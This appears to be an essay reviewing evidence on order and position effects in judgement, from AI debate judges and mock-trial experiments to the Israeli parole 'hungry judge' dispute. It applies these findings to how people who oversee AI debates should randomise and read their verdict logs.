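Carro and colleagues compared their two studies and concluded that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. The evidence that it depends on the judge is strong. When Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same simultaneous debates, swapping the arguments moved Gemma's accuracy by 65 points and Claude's by about 5 in the opposite direction.

The evidence about format is much weaker, because the two studies also differed in several other ways. The 2025 study used sequential debates on moral questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and openers chose their own side. The 2026 study used simultaneous debates on factual questions, with different judges, and the researchers assigned the sides. Any of these differences might explain why the second speaker did better in one study and the first speaker did better in the other.

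The debate format determines who gets the extra rebuttal, whichever model is judging. Simultaneous debate removes that advantage, but the judge still has to read one side first, and the order matters a great deal for a judge like Gemma. Carro and colleagues therefore recommend showing the judge both orders.

The 2025 study came close to separating the two advantages. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged simultaneous debates on the same 145 questions in both orders, but Carro and colleagues averaged the two orders when they compared the debaters. Reporting them separately would give $L$ for that judge. A fair estimate of $W$ would need new sequential debates in which a coin toss, rather than the opener, decides who argues which side. The difference between $W$ and $L$ would then measure the effect of the extra rebuttal.

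## Mock trials: early evidence against late evidence

Criminal trials resemble debates between AI advisors in that two sides argue for opposite answers, and people who did not see what happened decide which to believe. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In US federal courts, the prosecution makes its closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution replies. In Germany, the defendant has the last word.

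Psychologists have tested whether order matters since at least the 1950s by giving mock jurors the same evidence in different orders. These experiments therefore test order more cleanly than Liu and colleagues' four detective stories. In most of the recent mock trials, later evidence had more influence (a recency effect), which is the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result.

### The theft from the company safe

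In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) gave a theft case to 221 people, who read the evidence online one item at a time and could not go back. In the case, a company accuses an employee, Hans H., of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident eyewitness places him at the scene, and he drives the same uncommon type of car that a witness noticed there. But someone else saw him soon afterwards in a place that would have been hard to reach in that time.

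Half of the participants read the incriminating evidence first and the exonerating evidence afterwards. The rest read a balanced order that moved back and forth between the two. People who read the exonerating evidence last put the probability of guilt about 10 percentage points lower. They also convicted less often (32% against 40%), but a gap that small could easily be chance (p = .21). These conviction rates come from the published version (2020), as quoted in Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*.

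A second experiment, with 332 people, added the reverse order. Among those who gave only a final answer, the regression results imply conviction rates of 28% with the exonerating evidence last, 41% in the balanced order and 55% with the incriminating evidence last. Rearranging the same evidence almost doubled the chance of conviction. Engel and colleagues chose facts that make Hans more than 99.9% likely to be guilty when combined by the rules of probability, so hearing the exonerating evidence last moved people further from the verdict those probabilities favour.

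Engel and colleagues thought an early opinion might harden once people had stated it, so midway through they asked about half the participants which verdict they leaned towards. On average, asking made no difference to the final answers. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence by then, 60.5% leaned towards guilty, compared with 11.9% of those who had seen only exonerating evidence. By the end this difference had reversed, with the first group putting the probability of guilt at 53.3% and the second at 64.1%.

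Engel and colleagues describe this as people correcting for a one-sided start. "Overcorrection" seems a better word, because an accurate correction would have brought both groups to about 59.5%, the estimate in the balanced order, and both went past it.

### Law students and professional judges

Belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a first opinion, should lead people to give early evidence more weight than late evidence, an effect called primacy. For *Law and order effects*, a study of 407 law students, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) preregistered the prediction that they would find primacy. The students read about the murder of a taxi driver and then saw four pieces of evidence in two pairs: an eyewitness identification, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and CCTV footage. Each piece had an incriminating and an exonerating version, which pretests had shown to be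 about equally strong.

The students showed a recency effect, meaning that later evidence influenced them more. They rated the likelihood of guilt at 52.5 out of 100 when the incriminating pair came last and 42.3 when the exonerating pair did. Control groups ended at 86.1 after four incriminating pieces of evidence and 13.8 after four exonerating ones, so order mattered far less than content. Order had no detectable effect on whether the students would convict (p = .46).

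The students did not seem to notice that order had influenced them. When Maegherman and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of each piece of evidence, their ratings did not depend on when they had seen it. Asking judges what persuaded them is therefore unlikely to reveal an order effect.

Professional training does not seem to remove the effect either. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) asked 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland to rate the defendant's guilt in summaries of six real cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part. When the incriminating part came last, guilt ratings (converted to a 100-point scale) were higher by 14 points among judges, 12 among prosecutors, 8 among attorneys and 21 among laypeople.

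The laypeople may be more susceptible, but with groups this small the differences between them could be due to chance (p = .073). Participants also filled in the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they read the two parts in order. A supervised follow-up with psychology students found a recency effect again.

*Finishing Strong* (Costabile and Klein, 2005) also found a recency effect. In its four studies, mock jurors convicted more often when a critical piece of incriminating evidence came late in the trial rather than early, whether or not the evidence was admissible. Costabile and Klein argued that jurors remembered the late evidence better when they came to decide. If that is right, the effect should be weaker when people can reread the evidence.

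### Experiments that found primacy

Some older experiments found the opposite. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), Donald Pennington found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when the evidence of guilt came first. Philip Tetlock (1983) also found that early evidence had more influence, but this primacy effect disappeared when people knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. This suggests that primacy occurs partly because people don't pay attention to the second half of the evidence.

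In other cases, the early advantage came from framing rather than the evidence. Engel and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Wells and others in which the defence won more acquittals by making its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. Jurors learn from an opening statement what story to look for in the evidence that follows.

Nancy Pennington (not the Pennington of the 1982 experiment) and Reid Hastie argued that jurors fit the evidence into a causal story and then choose the verdict that matches it. Engel and colleagues' participants behaved in roughly this way. After reaching a verdict, they rated the evidence as more favourable to it, by about 5% of the scale, than they had rated the same kinds of facts in an unrelated setting. This happened equally in every order, so people evidently reshaped the evidence to fit a story, but not necessarily the first story they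 heard.

### A formula for recency

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a model of when to expect each effect. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts with a belief and adjusts it after each new item. Let $S_{k-1}$ be the belief before item $k$, from 0 to 1, and let $s(x_k)$ be the strength of that item, from −1 to 1. The general rule is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R],$$

where $R$ is the reference point against which the person compares the item and $w_k$ is the weight it gets. When the question is whether a claim is true, $R$ is 0, and every item counts either for the claim or against it.

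The weight depends on how much room the belief has to move. For an unfavourable item,

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \alpha\,S_{k-1}\,s(x_k),$$

and for a favourable one,

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \beta\,(1-S_{k-1})\,s(x_k).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence, each from 0 to 1. The rule contains a kind of contrast effect. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), the stronger a belief is, the more it falls with negative information and the less it rises with positive information.

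Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and reads two opposed items of strength 0.5 with full sensitivity. If the favourable item comes first, belief rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.75, and the unfavourable item then halves it to 0.375. In the reverse order, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.625, so in both orders the judge ends up leaning towards the later item.

The gap of 0.25 does not depend on where the judge started. For a favourable item of strength $p$ and an unfavourable one of strength $-q$, the algebra simplifies to

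$$\text{gap between the two orders} = \alpha\beta pq.$$

So recency should be largest when both sides have strong evidence and disappear when one side has none. Two items on the same side give the same result in either order. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, order never matters, because each item multiplies the odds by a fixed number and the product is the same in any order.

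The control groups in Maegherman and colleagues' experiment allow a rough check of the model. Two exonerating items cut the average guilt rating by 46%, and the next two cut what remained by 45%. Two incriminating items closed 48% of the distance to certainty, and the next two closed 44% of what was left. The formulas have nearly the same pattern. With those strengths, the model predicts an order gap of about $0.46 \times 0.48$, or 22 points. The actual gap was 10 points, about halfway between the model's prediction and the zero gap under Bayes' rule. The model seems to get the direction right and overstate the size, though averages can hide a lot of variation between people.

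Practice may not reduce order effects much. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found the predicted recency effect even after training meant to help people understand the task. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues and then learned the answer. The order effects remained after many rounds.

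### One answer at the end, complex evidence and long series

The formulas above describe a judge who updates after every item. A judge who waits until the end forms one overall impression of $n$ items and adjusts once:

$$S_n = S_0 + w_n\,[s(x_1,\ldots,x_n) - R].$$

This equation does not determine which items dominate the impression. For short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy, because the first items set the impression and the rest only modify it. For complex evidence, they predicted recency even when people give only one answer at the end. They reasoned that a whole complicated case is too hard to hold in mind, so people update as they read.

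A long series should push people towards primacy, because their attention fades and each new item moves them less. In the earlier example, suppose the judge gives full attention to the first item and a fraction $c$ of it to the second. The final belief is $0.75 - 0.375c$ if the favourable item comes first and $0.25 + 0.375c$ if it comes second. These are equal when $c$ is two thirds, and if $c$ is lower, the judge will favour the first item. Tiredness could therefore change the direction of an order effect as well as make judgments less accurate.

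Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared judging guilt as the evidence arrives with judging it at the end. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. People who answered after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Those who answered only after a complete set showed no significant order effect.

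The second group answered twice, once after each side's evidence. The test statistics imply that their ratings still leaned towards the later side by about 5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 10 either way. In a second experiment, 93 people answered after each piece of the first side's evidence and once after all of the second side's. Again, the gap was about 5 points and not significant. Both results are consistent with either no recency effect or a moderate one.

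Other experiments make the second reading more likely. The table gives average guilt estimates on a 0–100 scale, with the gaps calculated before rounding. The second figure for Qiao and Lagnado's "after each side" group is inferred from their test statistics.

| Experiment | When people answered | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | Once, at the end | 54 | 69 | 15 |
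| Engel and colleagues, second experiment | Halfway and at the end | 53 | 64 | 11 |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Once, at the end | 39 | 49 | 9 |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Halfway and at the end | 33 | 53 | 20 |
| Maegherman and colleagues | Before the evidence, halfway and at the end | 42 | 53 | 10 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, first experiment | After each side | 50 | about 55 | about 5 |
| Qiao and Lagnado, first experiment | After every piece | 48 | 67 | 19 |
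| Qiao and Lagnado, second experiment | After every piece from the first side, then once | 55 | 61 | 5 |

All eight gaps favour the later evidence. Waiting until the end to answer probably reduces this recency effect, as it did in two of the three experiments that compared ways of answering, but doesn't reliably eliminate it. This result is closer to what Hogarth and Einhorn predicted for complex evidence than to Qiao and Lagnado's conclusion that people who answer at the end are insensitive to order. These experiments don't test the prediction of primacy for long series, since Hogarth and Einhorn counted anything up to about a dozen items as short.

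The effect of order also depends on timing. Miller and Campbell (1959) rearranged the transcript of a damages suit so that all of one side's case came before all of the other's. The first side had the advantage when people received both cases back to back and gave their opinion a week later. The second side had the advantage when people received the cases a week apart and gave their opinion right after the second. With no delay at either point, neither side had an advantage.

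Forgetting explains this quite well. People remember a speech they have just heard much better than one from a week ago, but that advantage fades quickly, leaving a smaller, more durable advantage for whatever came first. Most AI debates correspond to the condition with no delay, in which Miller and Campbell found no effect. An overseer who reads a transcript on Friday and decides on Monday would be closer to the condition that produced primacy.

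### Sentencing demands as anchors

Lawyers also make demands, such as a specific prison term, and these influence judges differently from evidence. The prosecutor's number can act as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later estimates towards it even when it carries little information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) argued in *The Last Word in Court* that this makes speaking last a hidden disadvantage for the defence, because the prosecutor's demand also influences the defence lawyer, who then asks for a longer sentence than they otherwise would.

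Judges don't necessarily give more weight to the number they hear first. In *Combined Anchoring* (2021), a preregistered test with 475 law students, Imhoff and Nickolaus found no effect of the order of the two sides' demands. Both findings can be true if the order changes what the second lawyer asks for but not how the judge combines the two numbers.

The same distinction applies to AI debates. In a sequential debate about how many people a policy would affect, the second debater might move its estimate towards the first debater's number, even though the judge favors neither speaking position. Swapping the order of the finished speeches would not detect this, because the first number has already influenced the second speech. Simultaneous openings would prevent it in the first round.

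### Group deliberation and real juries

Real jurors discuss the case before deciding, but participants in every experiment in the table decided alone. Discussion might help if recency comes from forgetting, since one juror may remember an early point that another has forgotten. But everyone on a jury has heard the evidence in the same order, so they probably all lean the same way. Temple Law School quotes a 1968 article in which Robert Lawson asked whether order could frustrate deliberation.

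In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of real juries and found that the initial majority prevailed about nine times in ten. If groups mostly confirm their first vote, discussion can make a shared bias worse. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, the conviction rates were 28% and 55%, depending on the order of the evidence. If panels of three people with those rates followed their majority, they would convict 19% and 57% of the time, and the gap between orders would grow from 27 points to 38.

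Real trials offer little direct evidence about order because the prosecution normally presents its case first. A comparison of German and American courts would also have to account for every other difference between the two systems. The experiment with Polish judges comes closest to real practice, though its participants read summaries of less than two pages and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom.

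A previous case can also influence mock jurors. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, used two stories about starving sailors who kill and eat a shipmate. The victim is the captain, chosen fairly, in one story and the apprentice, chosen unfairly, in the other. People judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly when they read about it second, but order barely changed their view of the captain's case. In *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* (2019), the order in which 60 mock jurors watched a criminal and a civil trial did not predict either verdict, so the contrast effect may require two cases that invite comparison.

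### GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the Polish cases

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave the six Polish cases to two OpenAI models. They collected 720 final ratings from each model under the basic instructions and compared them with the original human ratings. The table shows how much higher the average guilt rating was, on the 1–10 scale, when the incriminating evidence came last.

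| Judge | Rated once, at the end | Also rated halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as the human participants. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was much less sensitive, though it still gave more weight to later evidence. Asking for a halfway rating widened the gap between the two orders for all three. People's final ratings moved further toward the side the later evidence supported, while GPT-4o's rose in both orders, and rose more when the incriminating evidence came last.

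Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order gap by 0.32 points, but the same instruction had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2's gap. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased its gap by 0.39 points. Telling the models to play a legal expert had no reliable effect on either one's gap. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they wrote out their reasoning first.

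An AI judge may be an unreliable stand-in for people when developers test for order effects, even if the two have similar averages. On these six cases, testing with GPT-4o would have given a roughly correct estimate of the effect in people, but testing with the more capable GPT-5.2 would have greatly underestimated it.

### From mock trials to written AI debates

The size of the effect probably carries over better than its direction. The 10-point shift in guilt ratings did not change how often Maegherman and colleagues' law students convicted. Criminal verdicts require near certainty, so a student who moves from 42 to 52 acquits either way. The judge of a debate, however, only has to say which side is more likely to be right. If the students' ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about 38% of them would have been above 50 with the exonerating evidence last, and about 55% with the incriminating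 evidence last. The shift would then have changed the winner in about one case in six.

That is not far from the 21.5-point gap in Liu and colleagues' debates, but their gap favoured the first speaker. Differences between the four stories may explain part of that, but debates also differ from mock trials in ways that could weaken recency. Liu and colleagues' judges gave one verdict at the end and could reread earlier speeches, which Engel and colleagues did not allow.

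Judges in mock trials also usually know the outline of the case before either side begins. Maegherman and colleagues, for instance, started with a neutral description of the murder. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' judges learned about the crime from the first debater, which may have given that side the kind of advantage Wells and others found for early opening statements. Experimenters could test this by giving half the judges a neutral summary first.

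Debates also alternate between the sides, which should reduce recency according to the belief-adjustment model. Suppose each side makes three speeches of strength 0.2 and the judge has full sensitivity. The gap between the two orders is then 24 points if one side gives all its speeches before the other begins, and 8 points if they take turns. However, the results from the two groups that read mixed evidence in Maegherman and colleagues' study do not fit this prediction. Guilt ratings averaged 42.7 when each pair ended with an exonerating item and 54.6 when it ended with an incriminating one. That gap of about 12 points is no smaller than the gap between the groups that read each side's evidence in a block. They combined the two mixed groups in their main analysis and did not test the difference between them.

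Answering the other side may matter more than speaking first or second. Engel and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Chester Insko in which the second statement had an advantage when it dealt with the opposing evidence and the first did not. When people knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, a first statement that dealt with the opposing evidence could beat a one-sided second one. In a sequential AI debate, an advantage for answering the other side would usually favour the second speaker.

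The way experimenters collect verdicts can also create recency effects. Asking for a new confidence rating after every speech, to see where judges change their minds, may increase the influence of the final speech. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, the order gap was about twice as large when participants gave one extra rating halfway through. Researchers who want both a running record and an undisturbed verdict would need a separate group of judges for each.

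## The Israeli parole board and the timing of breaks

Mock trials test the effect of changing the order of evidence within a case. The best-known evidence about queue position, meaning where a case falls in a judge's day, comes from real parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

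Some decline within each session was probably real. But it was probably much smaller than 65 points, and nobody has shown that hunger or tiredness caused it.

### Eight judges and two meals a day

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges averaged 22 years' experience and sat on two boards that handle about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device.

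A judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack break averaging 38 minutes and a lunch break averaging 57 minutes split the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take each break.

The judges turned down 64% of requests overall. Nearly half of these rejections were postponements, usually for about a month, which Danziger and colleagues counted as rejections because the prisoner stayed in prison in the meantime.

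The fall to "nearly zero" depends on the last few cases of the longer sessions. Danziger and colleagues plotted the first 95% of cases in each session, and they note in their supplement that plotting only the first 80% would show a fall of about 45 points. The fall is also less extreme when similar prisoners are compared. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison terms, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests in the first three places of a session and 9% to 27% in the last three, depending on time served. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session than at the end.

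Danziger and colleagues claimed that a legally irrelevant factor had changed the rulings, but they were more cautious about the cause. They suggested depletion, meaning that a judge whose mental resources had run low would choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. Granting a request did seem to take more work, since favourable rulings averaged 7.4 minutes and 90 written words, against 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. But the researchers did not measure the judges' hunger, mood or mental resources, and because every break included both food and rest, they could not tell which mattered.

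The popular version of the study, in which hungry judges keep people in prison, leaves out most of this caution. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, describes how writers on law and technology use it to argue for automated decision aids, on the grounds that machines do not get hungry. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who wrote that if hunger affected people that strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", and who considers the effect too large to be psychological.

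### Prisoners without lawyers

The study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their strength. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because a case's place in the queue depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings, and the judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the number of earlier prison terms had little or no relation to a case's position within a session.

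Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five prison and court officials, and learned that the board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually go last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's data, these prisoners accounted for about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

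This ordering can produce a decline even if the judge never tires. Suppose a judge hears three sessions of six, nine and twelve cases, and the prisoners in the last third of each session have no lawyers. Averaged over the three sessions, prisoners win 35% of the time in positions one to four, 28% in positions five and six, 25% in positions seven and eight, and 15% from the ninth position on. After each break, the judge starts on a new group with lawyers, and the rate returns to 35%. On a graph, this would look as if the judge tired gradually and recovered during each break.

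It would not look like a fall of 65 points, though. If a share $r_k$ of the prisoners at position $k$ have lawyers, the expected success rate there is

$$0.15 + 0.20\,r_k,$$

which can fall by 20 points at most. That leaves at least 45 of the 65 points unexplained, or 25 of the 45 points in the version without the last fifth of cases. It also leaves the starting rate unexplained, because 65% is far above the 35% that prisoners with lawyers achieved. Lawyers with several clients might add to the decline by presenting their strongest cases first, as Chatziathanasiou notes.

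Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, that few lawyers had several clients on the same day, and that the order of cases did not depend on the prison. Chatziathanasiou finds this reply incomplete. Danziger and colleagues had data on the prison for only five of the 50 days, and they did not report how much the decline shrank after controlling for lawyers. If it shrank from 65 percentage points to 30, it could still be statistically significant, but it would be a very different finding.

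Their account of the order also does not explain the positions of prisoners without lawyers, which a lawyer's arrival could not have determined.

### Long cases before lunch

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a decline could appear even if the cases did arrive in random order. His explanation is that judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, and that the long cases are more often the ones that succeed. He simulated a judge who decides every case correctly and never tires:

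1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
2. He gave each case a length, with an average of 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, plus random variation.
3. The judge worked through the cases until the next one would have pushed the session past 60 minutes. That case then became the first of the next session.
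4. Glöckner calculated the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

The share started at about 45% and fell steeply towards the end. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Of the cases the judge actually starts at that point, the share that succeed is

$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 0.13.$$

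The cases that don't fit in one session are heard at the start of the next, and by the same calculation, 48% of them are favourable. So a perfectly consistent judge appears harsher just before lunch than just after it.

The size of this effect depends a lot on how well a case's length predicts its outcome. In this version of the simulation, lengths had a standard deviation of about two minutes around their averages, compared with about five in the real data. Glöckner also tried a skewed distribution with a more realistic spread and reported similar results. With the parameters he gives for it, however, the share of favourable cases with five minutes left works out at 28% rather than 13%. Selection would still lower the success rate before a break, but probably not to near zero.

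The judge also needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges had no such information, but Glöckner thinks a thick file or a familiar lawyer might have given them enough. When he removed this foresight, so that the judge stopped only after running over time, the decline disappeared.

The fall in favourable rulings reappeared when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before it. Together these changes produced a fall of roughly 15 percentage points. Favourable rulings tend to take longer, and a judge is more likely to run out of time during a long case, so the final case of a session is more often favourable. Dropping the final cases therefore removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones.

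Glöckner estimated that time management could explain between 15 and 45 points of the original fall. He acknowledged that it doesn't easily explain why judges were also generous first thing in the morning, when no case was left over from just before a break. Some of the fall probably had another cause, because his explanation and the one about lawyers add up to the whole 65 points only at their upper limits. Reaching those limits would require lawyers' clients always to go first and judges to be good at guessing the length of a case they had not yet seen.

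### New data from the same setting

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) returned to the Israeli parole hearings with newly collected data. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The team analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and this time kept the last cases of each session.

The success rate fell from about 60% to about 30%, a decline half as large as the original. After controls for the judge, the session, whether a lawyer was present and the contents of the prisoner's file, each further position lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or 14 points over ten cases.

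According to officials, the Israel Prison Service set the order randomly at the time, although late vans and lawyers could change it. This differs from the 2011 account, in which the order supposedly depended on when the lawyer arrived. Still, Meier and colleagues checked twelve case characteristics and found that eleven had no clear relation to position. The exception was that later prisoners were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said.

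In these data, lawyers explain little of the decline in the success rate. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two, lawyers would account for only about 3 points of the difference between the early cases and the rest. Meier and colleagues also found that the success rate declined both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. It's unclear how far this settles the dispute about the original data, since only 40% of the prisoners in the new sample had lawyers, compared with about two thirds in Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's.

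Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation that judges save long cases for after the break. If so, the decline should mostly disappear without the first or last few cases of each session. When the researchers dropped the first three or the last three cases, the decline shrank but remained. Dropping the last five minutes of each session made little difference.

Another of their tests is less convincing. If judges avoid starting long cases late, the late cases should be shorter, and Meier and colleagues found no sign of this. But the margin of error was about 0.3 minutes per position in either direction, which adds up to three minutes over ten positions, or half the length of a typical case. The test could therefore have missed quite a large difference.

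The results on reoffending give another reason for doubt. Meier and colleagues treated queue position as a kind of lottery for parole, to test whether parole makes prisoners less likely to return to prison. Prisoners who appeared later returned more often, by about one percentage point per position. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole led to more reoffending. But the same pattern would appear if the later prisoners were higher risks to begin with, in which case the judges had a good reason to refuse them more often.

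The size of the estimate makes this second explanation hard to dismiss. Parole is estimated to lower the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their position, whereas the simple difference between prisoners who got parole and those who didn't was 13 points. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be as low as about 13 points. Meier and colleagues point out that borderline prisoners may benefit unusually strongly from release. They also note that adding controls for the prisoner's file barely changed the results, but the file might leave out things the judge learned at the hearing.

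In both datasets, judges were more likely to grant a request after granting the previous one, a pattern Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) found when they reanalysed the original data. This also fits poorly with depletion, because if granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted a request should be more tired and more likely to refuse the next one. The pattern would be expected if similar cases tended to come one after another, though it could also reflect the judge's mood that day.

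### Fasting judges and other courts

Soon after the original study came out, Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell University, told a reporter that the result seemed too neat. He suspected that someone had ordered the cases without the researchers realising, and wanted to see a similar result from another group of judges before believing it (*Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Scientific American, 2011). Researchers have since studied several other courts, but none has reported an effect nearly as large as the original.

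Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, studied judges who went without food for much longer than a morning. Their data covered about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over 50 years. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and the length of the daily fast varied with the court's latitude and the season in which Ramadan fell. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during Ramadan, and higher courts reversed their rulings less often.

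The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, a news report on the study, puts the increase at about 40%, with judges 10% more likely to acquit for each additional hour of fasting. Non-Muslim judges showed no increase. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if hunger by itself made judges much harsher.

But a religious fast differs from a late lunch, and Mehmood suggested in *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023) that the leniency might come from the idea of clemency in the ritual, which could outweigh any effect of hunger. Cases were also randomly assigned to judges but not to times of day, so the study cannot show whether the tenth case of a session goes worse than the first.

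Pretrial hearings in a large American city are more like parole hearings, because judges there decide case after case whether to release a defendant or set conditions such as bail. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and before dinner, even after adjusting for many observed differences between cases. But they did not fall during the rest of each session or recover after the meal. Time of day had no apparent effect on how often judges agreed with the prosecutor's bail request. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges tire during a session and recover when they eat.

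Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, examined all the traffic cases heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. At arraignments, the short first hearings, judges were less likely to dismiss charges late in a session than early in it, but there was no such decline at trials. Fatigue may matter more when a judge gets through many short hearings in a row. The arraignments, but not the trials, could also have been heard in an order related to the strength of the case.

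A much smaller study, *Tired Judges*, covered 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions. Case order and session length were related to the bail amounts both judges set, but to only one judge's level of engagement. With only two judges, it is difficult to tell a general effect from one person's habits.

The direction of the effect isn't consistent either. Meier and colleagues mention an analysis by Plonsky and others (2019) of asylum judges who decided up to five cases a day. These judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the reverse of the Israeli pattern. Five cases may be too few for fatigue to set in, but something other than fatigue evidently helped the later applicants.

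Of all these studies, the one by Meier and colleagues has the best evidence that the order of cases was nearly random, although that evidence comes from what officials told them. The study found a decline of about 14 points over ten cases.

### Reading the log of an overseer's verdicts

People who oversee AI systems will produce records much like the parole board's. Suppose that, in a log of verdicts on AI debates, human judges are right in 70% of their first 20 cases and 60% of their next 20. Fatigue would be a natural explanation for the drop.

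Two judges could produce exactly these figures without either of them getting worse. Suppose a careful judge is right 80% of the time and stops after 20 cases, while a hasty judge is right 60% of the time and gets through 40. Accuracy in the first half of the log is then the average of the two judges' accuracy, and accuracy in the second half is the hasty judge's alone. Comparing each judge's late verdicts with the same judge's early ones would reveal this.

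The explanations from the parole dispute also have close parallels when people judge AI debates. The software might put simple questions first, or group debates by subject and leave the hardest subject until last, as the parole board seems to have done with prisoners who had no lawyer. A judge with ten minutes left might skip a long transcript and open a short one. If judges do better on short transcripts, that choice would hide some real fatigue, and if they do worse, it would make them seem fatigued when they are not.

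A decline in the log therefore can't be attributed to fatigue unless the order of cases is known to be random. Unlike a court, an organisation that runs debates can easily randomise the order by having a computer shuffle the cases separately for each judge, so that the same debate comes early for some judges and late for others. The organisation should fix the number of cases in advance and not let judges skip or swap them. It should also keep the last cases of every session in the analysis and record any that a judge left unfinished.

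With a shuffled queue, detecting a 10-point fall in accuracy would take roughly 390 early and 390 late verdicts, by the same calculation as for speaking order. The study would need more verdicts if each judge contributed many of them, because some judges tire faster than others.

Organisations can also measure whether late verdicts are less accurate, which the parole studies could not, by including debates with known answers in the queue. Danziger and colleagues knew how often judges said yes but not how often they were right, so even a real decline in approvals might have meant that judges were too generous in the morning. Tired parole judges can fall back on keeping the prisoner in prison, but debate judges have no such default and may instead guess or stick with their first opinion. Recording each judge's opinion before the debate would help to distinguish between the two.

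## Do long runs of decisions wear judges down?

The decline within each session at the Israeli parole board could have come from depletion, a loss of vigilance, or the ordinary tiredness of doing one thing for hours. People tend to call all three fatigue, but each would change an overseer's verdicts in a different way. The evidence for depletion is poor, and the best field test, a study of Swedish nurses, found no large drift towards default choices over a shift.

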